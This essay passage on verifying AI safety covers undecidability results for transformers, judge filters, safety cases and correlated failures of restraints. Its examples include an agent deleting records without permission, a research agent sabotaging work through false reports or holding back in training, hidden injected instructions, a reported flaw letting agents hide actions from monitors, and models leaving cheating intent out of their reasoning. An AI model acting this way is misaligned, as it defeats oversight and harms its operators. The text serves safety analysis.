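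In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that tolerating a small amount of error does not make verification easier, and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. That conclusion depends on defining AI as technology for tasks whose possible failures nobody can list. It is too broad, because Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of trained networks designed for aircraft.

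Transformers can be much harder to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified kind in which each position draws information from only one other position. They ask whether such a transformer accepts any input at all, where accepting an input could represent misbehaving. They prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size and, under standard assumptions, the time grows even faster.

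The reason is that a small transformer can implement an enormous counter. For any number *n*, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer of moderate size whose shortest accepted input has at least

2^(2^*n*)

symbols. With *n* at 5, that is more than four billion. Testers could try every shorter input without seeing the behaviour. In practice, language models accept inputs only up to a fixed length, so such a behaviour might also never appear in use.

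Verification is impossible in general if a transformer's calculations can be arbitrarily precise. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that no algorithm can answer the corresponding verification question for every transformer of a certain type. A 2026 result cited by Bergsträßer and colleagues extends this to softmax attention, the usual kind in language models. Real computers store each number with a fixed number of digits, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* finds that with this limit the question generally becomes answerable, though answering it may take a great deal of computation.

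Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it ever performs a forbidden action. Suppose such a verifier existed. Given any program and input, one could write a new program that simulates the first in isolation and performs the forbidden action only if the simulation finishes. By checking the new program, the verifier would decide whether the original finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible to do for all programs in the 1930s. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The rulebook theorem for gatekeepers reflects the same limit.

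### Systems built to be checkable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that developers need not verify arbitrary programs because they can build systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed size. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and check every output, so the question always has a computable answer.

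Melo and colleagues acknowledge that something computable is not necessarily practical to compute. With *L* at 100, about a dozen letters of text, a million computers each checking a billion inputs a second would need about 40 million years to check every input.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose two ways to avoid the search. Developers can build a system from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Or they can add a filter, called a judge, and replace any output it rejects with a fixed one it is known to approve. Such a system never returns a rejected output, and proving this requires no knowledge of the model. But the proof guarantees only that the judge approved the output. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A trained judge would have the weaknesses of any learned filter.

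Melo and colleagues conclude that safety should come from a system's architecture, not from measures added to an arbitrary model afterwards. But their judge is an override, because developers could add it to any finished model that halts. Their argument therefore counts more against relying on inhibitors than against adding restraints after training.

Agents complicate the argument because they run a model repeatedly. The loop may run forever even if each call to the model halts, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of them. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps, or a penalty that rises over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile. The counter is more dependable, because the penalty works only if the agent responds to it as intended.

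In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one finite system can be checked, but argues that no procedure can certify a property across finite systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no general method can predict whether a safe system will remain safe after it modifies itself.

Developers can often avoid the first problem, since they need to verify only the system they intend to release. The second matters more for systems that change during use. Developers who control each update can verify every new version before releasing it, if each verification is feasible. They cannot do this for a system that rewrites itself without their approval.

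### What worst-case results say about one system

These theorems apply to methods that must work for every system in a class. Großmann thinks general guarantees of alignment are unattainable, but notes that the results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, the aircraft networks each had up to 2^300 cases, but proving the property about distant aircraft took only about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

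The difficult cases may also be unusual. The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues relies on transformers that contain huge counters. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot represent such counters and may be easier to verify. They report mixed evidence on whether training produces the compact transformers that make verification so hard.

The undecidability shown by Rice's theorem does not prevent someone from proving that a particular model can or cannot produce a given behaviour. A failed attempt at a proof is not evidence that the model is dangerous. When the verifier timed out on four aircraft networks, for example, it had not determined whether they had the property.

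The theorems do not rule out a proof about a particular large language model, but nobody has a method that comes close to producing one for a property as broad as never giving harmful advice. Developers have a better chance of verifying the small parts of a system that limit what the model can do, such as a counter that ends an agent's run or a shield with a simple model of its environment.

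## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Tests, inspections and proofs each support part of the claim that a restraint holds. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted them.

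### A small example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer records, and post-training has taught the agent to ask before it deletes anything. The company wants to claim that, over the next three months, the agent will delete records from the customer database without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. It expects the agent to do 20,000 tasks in that time, so it also has to show that it could tolerate up to about 20 unauthorised deletions.

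| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 tasks of the kinds tested | 6,000 independent trials without a failure | The agent recognised the tests, or the trials were near-copies of each other |
| Fewer than 1 in 2,500 real tasks are of a kind missing from the tests | No such task among 7,500 recent ones | Staff find new uses for the agent |
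| Neither rate rises during the three months | A frozen version of the model and a weekly review of its tasks | The supplier updates the model |
| The company can undo any deletion | A drill in which staff restored deleted records | The agent can also delete the backups |

The first two sub-claims use the statistical bound for a clean record. If the agent failed on every task of an untested kind, its overall failure rate would still be at most

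1/2,000 + 1/2,500 = 0.09%

which is just under the 0.1% in the claim. But each bound has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 10%. To have 95% confidence in both together, the company would need 97.5% in each, which takes about 23% more trials and recent tasks.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation with a name for each part of such an argument. The entries in the table's last column are defeaters, possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The notation also requires a side-claim that the sub-claims are together enough to establish the main claim. The side-claim is the weakest part of this example because the table omits some possibilities, such as a customer's message containing hidden instructions to delete records. The company would have to add a sub-claim about attackers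 or limit the main claim to records that outsiders cannot write to.

### Designed systems and trained models

In aviation, evidence for a safety case starts to accumulate long before the first flight. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but Feakins and colleagues stress that such tests are one step among many. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, not because its test flights ended without a crash.

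Engineers can do this because they built the aircraft from parts they understand. They can calculate the load a wing will bear from its shape and material, measure how often a pump fails, and combine the results, so their sub-claims follow the design. A language model consists mostly of units whose roles nobody knows, so the sub-claims have to concern the behaviour of the finished model. The table above does not explain why the agent asks before deleting. If the company added a lock in ordinary code that blocked every deletion without a manager's approval, it could argue from the design of the lock, much as an aircraft engineer would.

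Experience with one AI model also carries over less well to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The older industries do not eliminate risk either, and a nuclear plant always has some risk of a radioactive spill. British safety regulation requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. The owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

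### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in other industries, but that record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the techniques behind it.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of safety arguments in AI. Much of the AI work they reviewed argues, once a model is finished, that it is safe to release because its developers could find nothing wrong with it. A traditional safety case starts with development and continues until the system is withdrawn, so it also covers decisions about training data, design and the organisation. They also object to one AI template that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack"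 directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely justifies a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on similar grounds, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

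They recommend that developers list the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and record what remains. For example, to keep a model from helping with chemical or biological weapons, developers might start with the pretraining data, then add preference training, and then further safety training because preference training is imperfect. They would also record any side effects they accepted, such as a model that flatters users more.

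The point about timing is strong, because a record of careful data filtering can support the claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, which no number of refusals could establish. But a record of what developers did is useful only if someone knows what effect their work had. In the worked example by Feakins and colleagues, which covers weapons and deceptive models, the evidence consists largely of placeholders such as "an X% decrease", so the example shows how to organise the evidence but does not show that developers could obtain it. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI systems of this kind.

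### A case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for a system more capable than the records agent. Their hypothetical agent does AI research for the company that built it and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

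People may be unable to judge such an agent's work directly, so the developers train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, human judgement decides the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
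3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift past ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the system to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim deals with a problem that tests before release cannot settle, because the agent's tasks may change. The developers therefore keep debating the agent's answers and actions while it works, and retrain it at regular intervals. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. Up to a constant factor, the average harm per decision is then at most

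ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′

The first term, the loss from adapting to new tasks, shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, but the second does not, because retraining with the same debates cannot correct mistakes that the debates do not expose. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the bound would be useless. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to settings where a few errors do little damage, and say that the third and fourth claims do not hold elsewhere.

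For the fourth claim, developers would calculate how likely the agent is to make enough errors for successful sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes 10 errors, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 1 run in 9 million will contain 10 or more. But if they always come in groups of 10, about 1 run in 10 will, even though the average error rate is the same.

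Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. The argument needs a guarantee that the system did not hold back during training to avoid having certain strategies reinforced, and nobody knows how to provide one. They also leave the evidence blank for two supporting claims. The sketch is more useful for identifying missing research, which was one of its purposes. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could reach a decent safety case by combining it with other, independent arguments, even if each has flaws.

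### Three restraints and one shared weakness

Developers make a similar argument when they combine restraints. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can reach.

If three restraints each miss 1% of dangerous cases and fail independently, all three will miss the same case only once in a million dangerous cases.

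Now suppose that 1 case in 1,000 has some feature that defeats all three. Each restraint still misses 1% overall, so it misses about 0.9% of the other cases. The chance that all three miss is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times worse than before, although a separate test of each restraint would give the same result in both situations. A fourth restraint with the same weakness would hardly help.

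Different restraints on an AI system may share many weaknesses. A monitor built from the same base model as the agent may misunderstand the same unusual language. An agent that is good at finding software flaws may get past both its containment and its monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Monitoring also depends on how openly a model reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Training that made a model more deceptive could therefore weaken both its alignment and its monitoring.

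Developers can measure shared weaknesses by running all the restraints on the same cases and recording each one's result without letting any of them block a request. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful requests. If their failures were independent, about one request would get past both. If 20 get past both, the second filter misses 20% of the requests that the first one misses, and the pair misses 0.2% of all the harmful requests instead of 0.01%.

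For restraints *A*, *B* and *C*, the probability that all three miss is always

Pr(*A* misses) × Pr(*B* misses, given that *A* did) × Pr(*C* misses, given that *A* and *B* did)

This formula does not require the restraints to fail independently, but the last factor is hard to measure because few cases get past two good restraints. If only 1 in 10,000 does, developers need about three million cases to collect 300. They can learn something from fewer cases by deliberately causing a shared fault, such as switching off a server that two restraints depend on, and checking what else fails, although this reveals only the shared causes they thought to try.

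In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the example with three restraints, it is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 10%. A safety case that multiplies failure rates should estimate the beta factor and give the evidence for that estimate.

### Evidence gathered during use

A developer can also release a system in stages and use evidence from each stage to support the next. OpenAI moves a model from isolated research environments to internal use and then to public release, with a safety review before each step. It relies more on isolation and monitoring at first, when it is less certain of the model's alignment.

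How much a clean stage proves depends on the monitor. If the monitor catches a fraction *d* of failures, *n* tasks without a detected failure put the failure rate below about

3 / (*n* × *d*)

For the records agent, 6,000 tasks in real use without a detected failure would support a bound of 1 in 2,000 on the failure rate if the weekly review caught every unauthorised deletion, but only 1 in 1,000 if it caught half. The company can estimate *d*, the fraction of unauthorised deletions that the review catches, by planting some itself and counting how many the reviewers find.

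Rolling back to an earlier version or a narrower release limits the harm from a failure that the tests missed. If the company rolls back as soon as it detects a failure, an average of 1/*d* failures will have occurred by then, where *d* is the share of failures the review catches. If it catches half, the average is two. More may follow before the rollback takes effect. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the rollback works, especially since an automatic stop has already failed at OpenAI.

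Developers can also turn failures in deployment into tests for the next version. OpenAI recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

This way of learning is acceptable when the failures are lost records that the company can restore, but not when the first failure may be a catastrophe. A million conversations without a catastrophe would put the rate below about 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 catastrophes in a billion conversations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for risks that OpenAI prepares for in advance. The capabilities OpenAI tracks on this basis concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves.

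For these harms, the argument has to rest mainly on evidence that developers can gather without a failure, such as tests showing that an unrestrained version of the model lacks the ability to cause them, or a physical limit on what the model can reach. Near misses also help, because when one restraint stops a dangerous action that two others missed, developers learn about a shared weakness without the harm occurring.

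### Safety cases before training

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover development as well as release, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

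The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

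These rules address the danger of paper safety because they assign people to attack the argument and give people the power to act on what is found. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company, and may share its assumptions and commercial pressures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the measures would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put developers far ahead of current practice.

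OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after the September pause. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but they had not yet verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the following month OpenAI's leaders proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.
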